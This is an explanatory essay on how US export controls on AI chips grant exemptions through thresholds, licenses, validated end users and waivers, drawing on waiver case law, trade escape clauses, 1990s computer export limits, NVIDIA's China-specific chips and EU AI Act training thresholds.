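# License Exemptions and Waivers in the Control of AI Computing Power

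## What a license exemption is and how computing power is controlled

A control regime is a set of rules that forbids or limits access to something unless the authorities give permission. Governments have such regimes for weapons, nuclear material, certain chemicals and dealings with sanctioned states. Since October 2022, the United States has also had one for the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. An exemption is any rule or decision that allows something the regime would otherwise block. It may cover one shipment to one buyer, every product under a certain size, or a whole country, and it may last a month or have no end date.

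### Why chips are a target for control

Developers build AI systems out of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once they are public because copying them costs almost nothing, whereas a chip's capacity is unavailable to others while one company is using it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute suits regulation because officials can detect it, deny it to particular users and measure it, and because very few companies make the chips. Training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, in data centers whose buildings, cooling and power supply are hard to hide.

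A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips in the most advanced size classes. It depends on lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) that only the Dutch company ASML makes. NVIDIA, an American company, had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures are some years old, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration could change. But for now, a government with authority over a handful of firms can regulate most of the world's supply.

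Chip controls have limits. Finding a data center does not reveal what its owner is computing there. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. A finished model also needs far less compute to run than it took to train, so copies can spread to places that could never have produced the original. This matters for exemptions because a government can withdraw permission to buy chips but cannot recall a model that someone has already trained on them and shared.

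### Export licenses and training thresholds

Control of compute takes two legal forms, one of which is the export license. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a license to leave the country and who gets one. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets it change the rules without the notice and public comment that most American regulation requires. BIS can therefore create or remove an exemption on the day it publishes the change.

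Whether a shipment of chips needs a license depends on the chips' performance, the destination, where the buyer or its parent company is based and, in some cases, the use. Entry 3A090 of the control list sets the performance limits. Destinations fall into country groups, and the most restricted group for this purpose is D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The license requirement also applies to deliveries elsewhere if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The control on use is the newest. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to chips for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of compute to such companies.

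BIS decides whether to grant a license under a review policy that depends on the class of goods and the destination. Some policies set a "presumption of denial", which the applicant must overcome to get the license. Others call for "case-by-case" review, which starts with no presumption for or against approval.

The rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. NVIDIA designs its H200 chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November 2026 rule kept the provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

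The other form of control is a legal duty that applies above a training threshold, which is a set amount of computation used to train a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold may have to publish a safety plan, for example, or report serious incidents. Export controls can stop a sale outright, but under this kind of duty the developer may go ahead as long as it complies. Lawmakers could also require a license at the same threshold, and a developer would then need permission before training began.

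### TPP and FLOP

The two forms of control use different units. Export rules measure a chip's speed in total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition, which appears in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count that way, so in practice one takes the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each input. Multiplying by the bits puts chips on a common scale: many run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and without the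 correction a seller could choose whichever figure suited it.

NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the H200. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and BIS counts only the speed without it. On its datasheet for the closely related H100, NVIDIA gives speeds without sparsity as half those shown. Halving the H200 figure in the same way gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result (989.5 × 16). If the results differed, BIS would count the highest. The South China Morning Post reports the same figure, citing the investment analysts Bernstein Research.

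Entry 3A090 places a chip in its top class at 4,800 TPP, so the H200 is a little over three times the limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes it as almost ten times the limit, presumably using the lower threshold of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon. Both figures are correct, but the second makes an H200 license seem more generous.

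A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. TPP describes how fast a chip can work, so even an unused chip has its full TPP, whereas FLOP accumulate only while the chip is working. Ten thousand H200s working at their 16-bit peak without a pause would need about 117 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the order of magnitude that some lawmakers have chosen as a threshold. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

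### Five ways through a rule

Permission can reach a buyer or developer by five routes, and these differ most in how much anyone outside can observe.

| Way through | Example | Who decides | Application needed? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling below a threshold | A chip designed to stay under the export limits | The rule-maker draws the line; the seller or developer checks its own position | No | The line, yes; who relies on it, mostly no |
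| General license or license exception | A standing permission for humanitarian transactions | The agency writes the terms; users judge whether they meet them | No, though some require notice | The terms, yes; each use, seldom |
| Advance approval of a buyer | A vetted foreign data center that may receive chips without a license for each shipment | A committee of government departments | Yes, once | Yes, in a list of approved buyers |
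| Specific license | Permission for one sale of H200s to a Chinese customer | BIS, with other agencies | Yes, for the stated transaction | Ordinarily no |
| Waiver or suspension | A one-year pause in a BIS rule | An official or the government | Often not | Usually, if the government announces it |

Products below a control threshold are exempt without anyone granting an exemption. The standard example is NVIDIA's H20, a slower relative of the H200 that, according to the Institute for Progress, NVIDIA designed specifically to comply with the export rules. Definitions can also exempt products automatically, as 3A090 does by excluding chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

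General licenses come from American sanctions law, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. OFAC's *Are there exceptions to sanctions prohibitions?* describes them as "self-executing," meaning that anyone who meets the published conditions may go ahead without applying. OFAC uses "exemption" only for transactions that a prohibition does not cover, such as personal communications in certain sanctions programs. In the broad sense of the word, general licenses are exemptions too, as is every other entry in the table.

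The export-control counterpart of a general license is a license exception, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *License Exceptions* defines as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, goods that would otherwise need a license. Using some exceptions is close to applying for a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS created one called "notified advanced computing" in 2023. An exporter relying on it may have to notify BIS before shipping, which gives the agency a chance to object that it does not have under an ordinary exception.

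With advance approval, the government examines the buyer instead of each sale, and an approved buyer is called a "validated end user". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, the government considers whether the applicant is a reliable recipient, whether it meets the program's criteria, and which of its facilities may receive which goods. The End-User Review Committee, which includes representatives of the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, votes on each buyer's status. Under the bureau's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, adding a buyer takes a unanimous vote, while removing one takes only a majority. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers. If a buyer is refused, its suppliers can still apply for ordinary licenses.

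A specific license permits one applicant to carry out a stated transaction, and it gives officials the most detail. For advanced AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, and it generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. An order for 1,000 H200s would come to about 15.8 million TPP. The public can read the review policy, such as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But BIS ordinarily keeps license applications and its decisions on them confidential.

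A waiver is a decision not to apply a rule or penalty in a given case or for a given period, while a suspension lifts the rule for everyone. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. The suspension was to last one year, until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. Governments can also decline to enforce a rule without formally suspending it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips from the last days of the Biden administration, but it left most of the rule formally in place for eighteen months before rescinding it. Morrison Foerster reasonably complains that companies spent that time unsure which parts were still valid.

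### Integrity and legitimacy

Exemptions affect a regime's integrity and its legitimacy, which are easy to confuse. Integrity is how far the regime still withholds what the government set it up to withhold. Legitimacy is how far the people and states it binds or affects accept it as justified and even-handed.

The AI Diffusion Rule had a legitimacy problem. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of country, and American industry and allied governments protested. BIS never enforced it, so despite its broad scope it kept no chips from anyone. The rule is an imperfect test of how a regime without exemptions would fare, because it contained several license exceptions and a new administration had taken office in the meantime. Still, allies objected largely because the rule applied to them, and a wider exemption for allies would have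 partly met that objection.

Integrity can fail much less visibly. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces one gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. The agency reaffirmed that view in 2014. Until November 2026, therefore, export controls did not bar a data center from renting chips remotely to a Chinese company that could not have imported them without a license, an arrangement that suited both cloud providers and their customers.

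One rough measure of integrity is the exempted share, which is the amount that exemptions release divided by the amount the rule would have withheld without them. If a rule would keep 100,000 identical chips out of a country and specific licenses let in 20,000, the exempted share is 20%. (For a mix of chips, it makes more sense to count TPP, since one H200 has as much computing power as several weaker chips.) Now suppose that companies in that country also rent 80,000 chips abroad, which the rule never covered. The exempted share is still 20%, although the companies have as much computing power as they would have had without the rule. The measure's accuracy depends on correctly identifying what the rule was meant to withhold, and it doesn't count smuggled chips.

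## Why control regimes allow exemptions, and what makes one safe

Officials write a general rule before they have seen most of the cases it will cover. In some cases, enforcing it will burden someone heavily without serving the rule's purpose. The usual remedy is to let the person affected ask for an exemption. There is an old argument in American law over whether officials should have the power to grant exemptions, and one of the leading cases concerns a radio station that wanted to broadcast at night.

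### A safety valve for general rules

WAIT, an AM station in Chicago, had to go off the air at sunset. AM signals travel much farther in the dark, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reserved certain frequencies at night for stations that could reach thinly populated areas with no local radio. At night, WAIT's frequency was reserved for broadcasters in Texas. The station proposed an antenna that would point its signal away from the areas the rule protected, which would break the rule without defeating its purpose. In 1967 the FCC returned the application as unacceptable, partly because the plan would violate its rules.

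In *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said an agency cannot refuse a waiver just because it would break a rule, since every waiver would. The court tied an agency's freedom to govern by general rules to having a "safety valve" for special cases. An agency that can grant waivers in hardship cases can enforce the rule more strictly against everyone else.

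The court also required applicants to give specific facts that justify a waiver, and said the agency should not tolerate the "evisceration of a rule by waivers". The agency should grant waivers only under a relevant standard, preferably written into a rule and otherwise explained in published opinions. Chip licensing falls short of this because outsiders cannot see BIS's decisions and so cannot check whether it treats similar applicants alike.

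The FCC refused the waiver again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972), so WAIT gained only a better explanation. Judge Danaher had argued in his 1969 dissent that the FCC considered the request properly the first time and that WAIT had failed to justify a waiver. The owners knew when they bought the station that it could broadcast only by day, and Chicago already had more than 25 AM stations.

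### Broad waiver powers and favoritism

WAIT wanted an agency to set aside its own rule for one applicant. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) supports the much larger power of an agency to set aside major provisions that Congress itself enacted. Its examples include the No Child Left Behind Act, a schools law from the George W. Bush administration, and the Obama administration's health care law. Barron and Rakoff argue that Congress will more readily enact detailed rules if it knows that an agency can correct them. Those details then give the agency a baseline, because telling it to match the effectiveness of a specified scheme is more precise than telling it to be effective. Waivers also let an agency update a law that a deadlocked Congress cannot amend.

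Waivers alone can only partly keep a compute statute up to date. Suppose Congress wrote a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP into a statute. If the threshold caught large models that turned out to be harmless, a waiver would solve the problem. But as algorithms improve, developers will eventually get the same abilities from smaller training runs that fall below the threshold, and a waiver cannot impose new duties on them. Barron and Rakoff think the waiver power may be most useful when the agency can also replace the rules it waives, and a compute statute would need that power to replace rules to stay current.

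They concede that waivers can obscure who is responsible. Congress can claim credit for a strict law that it expects never to take effect, and leave the president with the political blame for waiving it.

Favoritism is the more familiar worry. The Cato Institute (2011), a libertarian think tank, complained that Congress passes sweeping laws and then lets officials waive the parts that get in the way of "the well connected". A waiver can help one influential company alone, whereas if a rule has no exemptions, the company can only lobby to change it, which would usually help its competitors too.

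Officials can also use waivers to get what they want, and they can demand more when a rule is harsher, because an exemption from it is worth more. *Federalizing Education by Waiver?* describes how, in 2011, the Secretary of Education offered states relief from No Child Left Behind only if they adopted policies that had already stalled in Congress. Since 80% of their schools faced serious sanctions, the states had no real choice.

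The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed such worries in Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). The recommendation asks agencies to consider setting standards and procedures for approving waivers, and encourages them to seek public comment on both the standards and individual waivers. This is sensible but mild, since it leaves the choice to the agencies. Comment on individual waivers would also be awkward for chips, because a published application would show competitors who was buying and how much. Comment on the standards avoids this problem, but buyers can arrange their affairs to meet a published standard on paper.

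### What an escape should cost

Governments face a similar problem when they make promises to each other, but often no court can require them to give reasons. Many trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) concluded from a mathematical model that an escape clause can keep an agreement going, but only if a country must give something up to use it.

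The model has two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. Each does better if both keep the promise than if neither does, but better still if it raises its own barriers while the other complies, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to raise barriers varies from year to year, and neither government can predict how strong it will be in the future. For instance, a price shock may suddenly make protection very valuable to a government.

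Take first an agreement with no escape, in which each government responds to any breach by ending cooperation for good. Both can be relied on to comply only if

max B < δ / (1 − δ) × (P − N)

B is what a government gains by breaking the agreement this year, and max B is the most it could ever gain. P is its expected yearly payoff when both comply, N is its payoff when neither does, and δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, the fraction is 9, so max B must be less than nine years of the benefits of cooperation. A bad enough shock breaks the agreement permanently, even if the pressure would have passed within a year.

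If the agreement also includes an escape that costs k, a government whose gain from a breach is smaller than k keeps its promise. If the gain is larger, the government pays k, raises its barriers for the year and then returns to the agreement. This works only while k is no higher than K, the cost at which paying and quitting for good are equally attractive. If k is above K, a government under heavy pressure quits.

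Before any of this, the two governments bargain over the cost, k. If they are identical, they choose the cost that makes the agreement most valuable to both, up to the ceiling. In trade, the cost has often been compensation, meaning that the government lowers some other barrier or accepts retaliation. No outside body has to force a government to bear the cost, because doing so publicly keeps it in good standing. The international institution only has to confirm that the government has borne it.

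An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose keeping a rule is worth 60 a year to a government, and each year the pressure to break it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. For simplicity, the government considers one year at a time, so its ceiling K is 60.

| Cost of the escape | How often the government uses it | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No escape exists | Never | The government quits once pressure passes 60, a 40% chance each year |
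| 0 | Every year | It survives on paper but is never applied |
| 30 | 70% of years | It survives and applies in 30% of years |
| 59 | 41% of years | It survives and applies in 59% of years |
| 70 | Never | The government quits once pressure passes 60, as if there were no escape |

Without an escape, the rule has less than a 1% chance of lasting ten years (0.6^10). With an escape costing just under 60, it lasts indefinitely, and the government uses the escape in about 40% of years. If the government valued later years too, the ceiling would be higher, but the pattern would be the same.

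The example, like the original model, treats political pressure as something that happens to a government. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that this misses something important, because pressure also depends on the incentives that the rules create. If companies know that an exemption is available, they have more reason to lobby for it. If lobbying adds 20 to the pressure every year, the government uses the escape costing 59 in 61% of years instead of 41%.

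### Evidence from trade

Governments' use of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, fits the prediction that they use escapes more when the penalty is smaller. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked its general escape clause, which entitled exporters to receive compensation or retaliate, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They had used antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that a government judges to be unfairly cheap, more than 2,000 times since 1970. Governments that impose these tariffs don't have to compensate anyone.

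Governments also avoided the escape clause by pressing exporting countries to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Negotiators later banned those arrangements and made the clause easier to use by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years. Compute controls had a similar gap until November 2026, since stricter licensing would have pushed Chinese companies toward renting chips abroad.

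It is harder to show that escapes lead governments to cooperate more. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) compared countries with a domestic antidumping system to countries without one. Those with a system were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, promised tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. A country that already favors trade might both adopt antidumping laws and cut tariffs, so the study corrected for this statistically.

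Studies of how governments use antidumping duties disagree. *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?* (Moore and Zanardi, 2009) examined 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004 and found no support for the safety-valve argument. In some countries, antidumping actions may even have slowed tariff cuts.

Ketterer (2015), in *Antidumping Use and Its Effect on Trade Liberalization*, found the opposite for the European Union. In the trade round that ended in 1994, the EU cut tariffs by an average of 3.6 percentage points on products that had been through an antidumping investigation and by 2.7 points on others. The difference remained after adjusting for other influences. Ketterer used product-level data and argues that the industry-wide averages in earlier research could hide such effects. The result may also reflect the setting, since the EU was making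 binding cuts in a coordinated negotiation.

Even if escape clauses were clearly linked to lower tariffs, markets might stay about as closed as before. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, reports critics' view that governments may simply be replacing tariffs with barriers that are harder to see. Kucik's own study of 330 trade agreements found that the mix of industries in a country strongly predicts how flexible its agreements are. Companies that compete with imports want escape clauses, and exporters bear much of the cost. An escape clause may therefore exist because an influential industry wanted it, whether or not it helps the agreement last.

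The trade evidence supports charging for exemptions more strongly than it supports the claim that exemptions strengthen a regime. None of it comes from security controls, where a one-year exemption can do lasting damage.

### Why chips fit the model badly

The model treats each year as a fresh start, which is wrong for compute. When a trade escape ends, the government lowers its barriers and imports resume, but chips obtained under an exemption from controls stay where they are after the exemption ends.

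As a toy example, suppose buyers in a restricted country would import 100,000 chips a year without the rule, and each chip works for five years. If the government lifts the rule in four years out of ten, exemptions release 400,000 of the 1,000,000 chips the rule would have withheld, an exempted share of 40%. But those chips keep running after the rule returns. The chance that the rule was in force for all of the last five years is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so buyers have working exempted chips in the other 92% of years. They would also have good reason to stock up while the rule is lifted. If they bought two years' supply each time, the exempted share would rise to 80%, even with the rule in force 60% of the time.

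Any model that buyers train on the chips may outlast the chips. A cap on the number of chips would limit this training, but an expiry date on the permission does not.

Permissions tend to be hard to withdraw even when the government has the legal right to do so. WAIT offered to give up its night broadcasts whenever the FCC needed the frequency for something else. In its 1972 decision, the D.C. Circuit accepted that such a grant would create "a vested interest" and leave the FCC less free to change course. A cloud company that has built a data center around licensed chips would have a similar interest in keeping its supply and much more money at stake.

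The model also assumes that the government using an escape bears the burden of it. When the United States exempts a chip sale from its own export controls, it has no treaty partner to compensate, and an American company gains a customer. By default, then, the escape carries almost no penalty, and in the toy example the government uses that kind of escape every year. Some of the burden falls on allied governments that are holding back their own suppliers. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on treaties, Helfer notes that states have less reason to invest in complying when they expect their partners to use an escape.

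Arms control treaties may be a better comparison. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had no temporary escape, although some allowed a party to withdraw after giving notice. They suggest the reason is that leaders face fewer domestic surprises over arms than over trade. Another possible explanation is that missiles built during a one-year suspension would still exist when it ended. Security treaties often make permanent exit difficult too. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Compute controls face commercial pressure, as trade agreements do, and govern goods that last, as arms treaties do, so governments will keep wanting exemptions whose effects they cannot fully reverse.

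### Six questions for any exemption

How safe an exemption is depends on the answers to six questions. WAIT's request shows how they apply to a simple case.

| Question | WAIT's request | What to look for with compute |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it let through? | Night broadcasts to about 4.4 million people, with some interference for about 2.2 million others | The exempted share, counted in TPP and over the chips' working life |
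| On what conditions? | An antenna that limits interference | Whether anyone checks the conditions after delivery |
| For how long? | Until the FCC needed the frequency | How long the chips will work, as well as when the permission expires |
| Who decides? | The FCC, with review by a court | Whether those deciding gain by saying yes |
| Who can see it? | Anyone, since the FCC published its reasons | Whether outsiders can add up the total |
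| Can it be undone? | On paper, though the court doubted it would be easy | Whether withdrawing permission takes back any computing power |

A poor answer to one question can be acceptable if another answer makes up for it. For example, chips sold under a one-time license for 1,000 cannot be recalled, but the license covers no more than that number. A standing permission with no quantity limit is much riskier if its users do not have to report their shipments, because officials may not learn what share of chips was exempted until the chips are already running.

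## Chips, models and developers left out by thresholds and definitions

A threshold works like a standing permission with no quantity limit and no duty to report. An American company that sells a gaming chip rated at 4,700 TPP, or trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, may never have to contact a regulator at home. The officials who set the threshold therefore decide much of what a regime will allow before anyone applies. In the best-documented case, they had very little evidence on which to base the number.

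### American limits on computer exports, 1996 to 2002

Long before AI chips, the United States controlled exports of high-performance computers. It rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS measures a machine's theoretical speed.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four "computer tiers". Exporters needed no license for Tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan. For Tier 2, which covered parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, they needed a license for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included Russia, China and India, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for buyers with links to the military or to weapons programs. Tier 4 countries, which Washington accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing.

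The limits did not stay put. In July 1999 the administration promised to review them every six months, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). (CTP, or composite theoretical performance, is the quantity that MTOPS measure. The license exception of that name let exporters ship computers below the limit without applying.)

| Date of rule | Tier 3 limit, in MTOPS | Other changes |
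|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | The four tiers begin |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, with 6,500 for military ones to follow | Tier 2 limit rises from 10,000 to 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000, up from 20,000 | Tier 2 limit rises from 33,000 to 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers | Tier 2 countries join Tier 1 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | |

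The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland into Tier 1 in the same rule that raised the military limit. The abstract of the bureau's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* gives the civilian figures for that year. In its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), the bureau described the increase to 85,000 as the president's sixth revision. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) then raised the limit to 190,000 under President Bush, citing rapid advances in technology, as it had for earlier increases.

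The Tier 3 civilian limit rose faster than technology alone can explain. It grew 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. From August 1999 it doubled about every eight months. Chipmakers of the time needed roughly two years to double the number of transistors on a chip.

Computer makers argued that such machines were on sale everywhere, so licensing them only lost American companies business. They had a point about the slowest machines, because a 2,000 MTOPS limit had come to cover some desktops. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, a Pentium III, a common processor in home computers, ran at between 930 and 2,630 MTOPS. But a limit of 85,000 MTOPS was more than 30 times the speed of the fastest Pentium III, so the speed of home computers does not justify setting it that high.

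The administration settled on the 1996 limits in 1995. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), traced them mainly to a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind either figure. The study named six factors that make a computer hard to control, including its size, its price and the number sold, but its cutoffs were vague. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

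The study's reasoning was also somewhat circular. It treated a computer as uncontrollable once American companies had sold it openly for two years, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and nobody knew where the old ones went. On that test, any computer becomes uncontrollable if the government allows its sale. GAO asked instead whether buyers in Tier 3 could get equivalent machines elsewhere without restriction, and found that they mostly could not. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and the other suppliers, Japan, Germany and Britain, had similar export controls. *Export Controls*, a summary of GAO's testimony, adds that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3.

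The other half of the question was what buyers might do with the computers. The Stanford team was supposed to assess this but said the government lacked the data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. In June 1998, two and a half years after the government raised the limits, an Energy Department study concluded that faster computers could help the Chinese nuclear program in particular.

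The Commerce Department replied that the old controls were a relic of the Cold War and that foreign availability was too narrow a test in a global market. It also argued, reasonably, that a limit on each machine restricted a determined buyer less every year, because buyers could link many ordinary computers together or add processors to some machines after delivery without the seller's knowledge. GAO accepted this argument, but found no evidence that any country of concern had covertly upgraded an American computer. Commerce also claimed that computing power was secondary for many military uses, but when GAO asked for the research, Commerce provided only the Stanford study.

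Export licenses for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, and almost 96% of exports over two years went out without one. The share of sales that the exemption made possible was much lower, since the old rule would not have stopped most of them. About 72% of the machines went to Tier 1 countries, and Commerce had refused just one application in 1995. The government mainly gave up the chance to review buyers before the computers left. Exporters now had to decide whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military, often without information that only the government had. By September 1997 they had shipped 77 computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. Separately, 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

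Congress restored part of the review. From 1998, exporters had to notify Commerce before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, and the government had ten days to object. Later rules raised the notification level along with the license limit, so this safeguard also covered fewer computers.

LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls* reports that GAO repeated its complaint in testimony, saying the January 2001 increase failed to address all the significant military uses of computers at the new level. A second GAO report, also called *Export Controls* (2002), asked for more thorough analysis to justify the move to 190,000 MTOPS. Neither the testimony nor the report reversed the increases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that 190,000 MTOPS became the general control level in December 2003. Below that level, exporters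 no longer needed even a license exception, except for embargoed and sanctioned countries.

### Chips that NVIDIA built to fit

The computer makers of the 1990s mostly waited for the government to raise the limit. NVIDIA has redesigned its products instead.

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it both reached 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly pass intermediate results to each other. But a manufacturer could avoid the license requirement by keeping a chip below either threshold.

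NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds, at 4,992 TPP and exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had slower links. It later adapted its newer H100 the same way and called the result the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed, in gigabytes per second | How it avoided the limit | What the government did next |
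|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Links slower than 600 | Dropped the link condition in October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Links slower than 600 | Dropped the link condition in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Speed just under 2,400 TPP, with a large chip area | Required a license from April 2025 |

The October 2023 rule controlled any data-center chip with at least 4,800 TPP, however slow its links to other chips. Manufacturers could still have avoided this limit by selling several small chips, each under it, that together do the work of one large chip. BIS therefore added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The rule also controlled data-center chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of 3.2 or more.

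The H20 falls below both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% under the first. Its area is roughly 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9, which is under the second. NVIDIA restored the fast links, since BIS no longer counted them, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the standard H100. A chip that is generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and often spends more time reading than calculating. The H20 was therefore strong for running trained models, though weak for training them, with 15% of the H100's TPP. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a license to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth. The government later agreed to grant such licenses.

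The 2023 limit still worked better than the one it replaced. NVIDIA met the earlier limit by slowing the links between chips, which left the H800's rated speed intact, but it had to give up 85% of that speed to meet the 2023 limit. The company cut only what BIS measured both times, so the limits' effectiveness depends largely on whether officials measure the capability they want to restrict.

The A800 and H800 were exempt for about a year and the H20 for about eighteen months, and chips sold in those periods kept working after the exemptions ended. In December 2024, more than a year after BIS closed the gap for the A800 and H800, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had arranged the computation to work around the chips' slow links. If the 2022 rule was meant to keep China from training advanced models on leading American chips,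 all 2,048 belong in the exempted share.

Gaming chips show the same pattern on a smaller scale. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 exceeded 4,800 TPP, so for China the company made a 4090D with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700. This redesign is hard to object to, because BIS had decided that a consumer graphics card below 4,800 TPP was acceptable.

### Training thresholds in Europe, California and New York

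DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below all the main thresholds that laws on training apply to models and developers. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter in use for each token (word fragment) in the training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the lowest of these thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce any risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

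The Act lets a developer rebut the presumption. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. This procedure has a written standard and puts the burden on the developer, and it is close to the safety valve that the court asked for in WAIT's case.

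The Commission can also designate a model that is under 10^25 FLOP, based on factors such as its test results, its range of inputs and the number of people and businesses using it. It can also change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Companies therefore cannot rely completely on the number, which is both a strength and a drawback of this approach.

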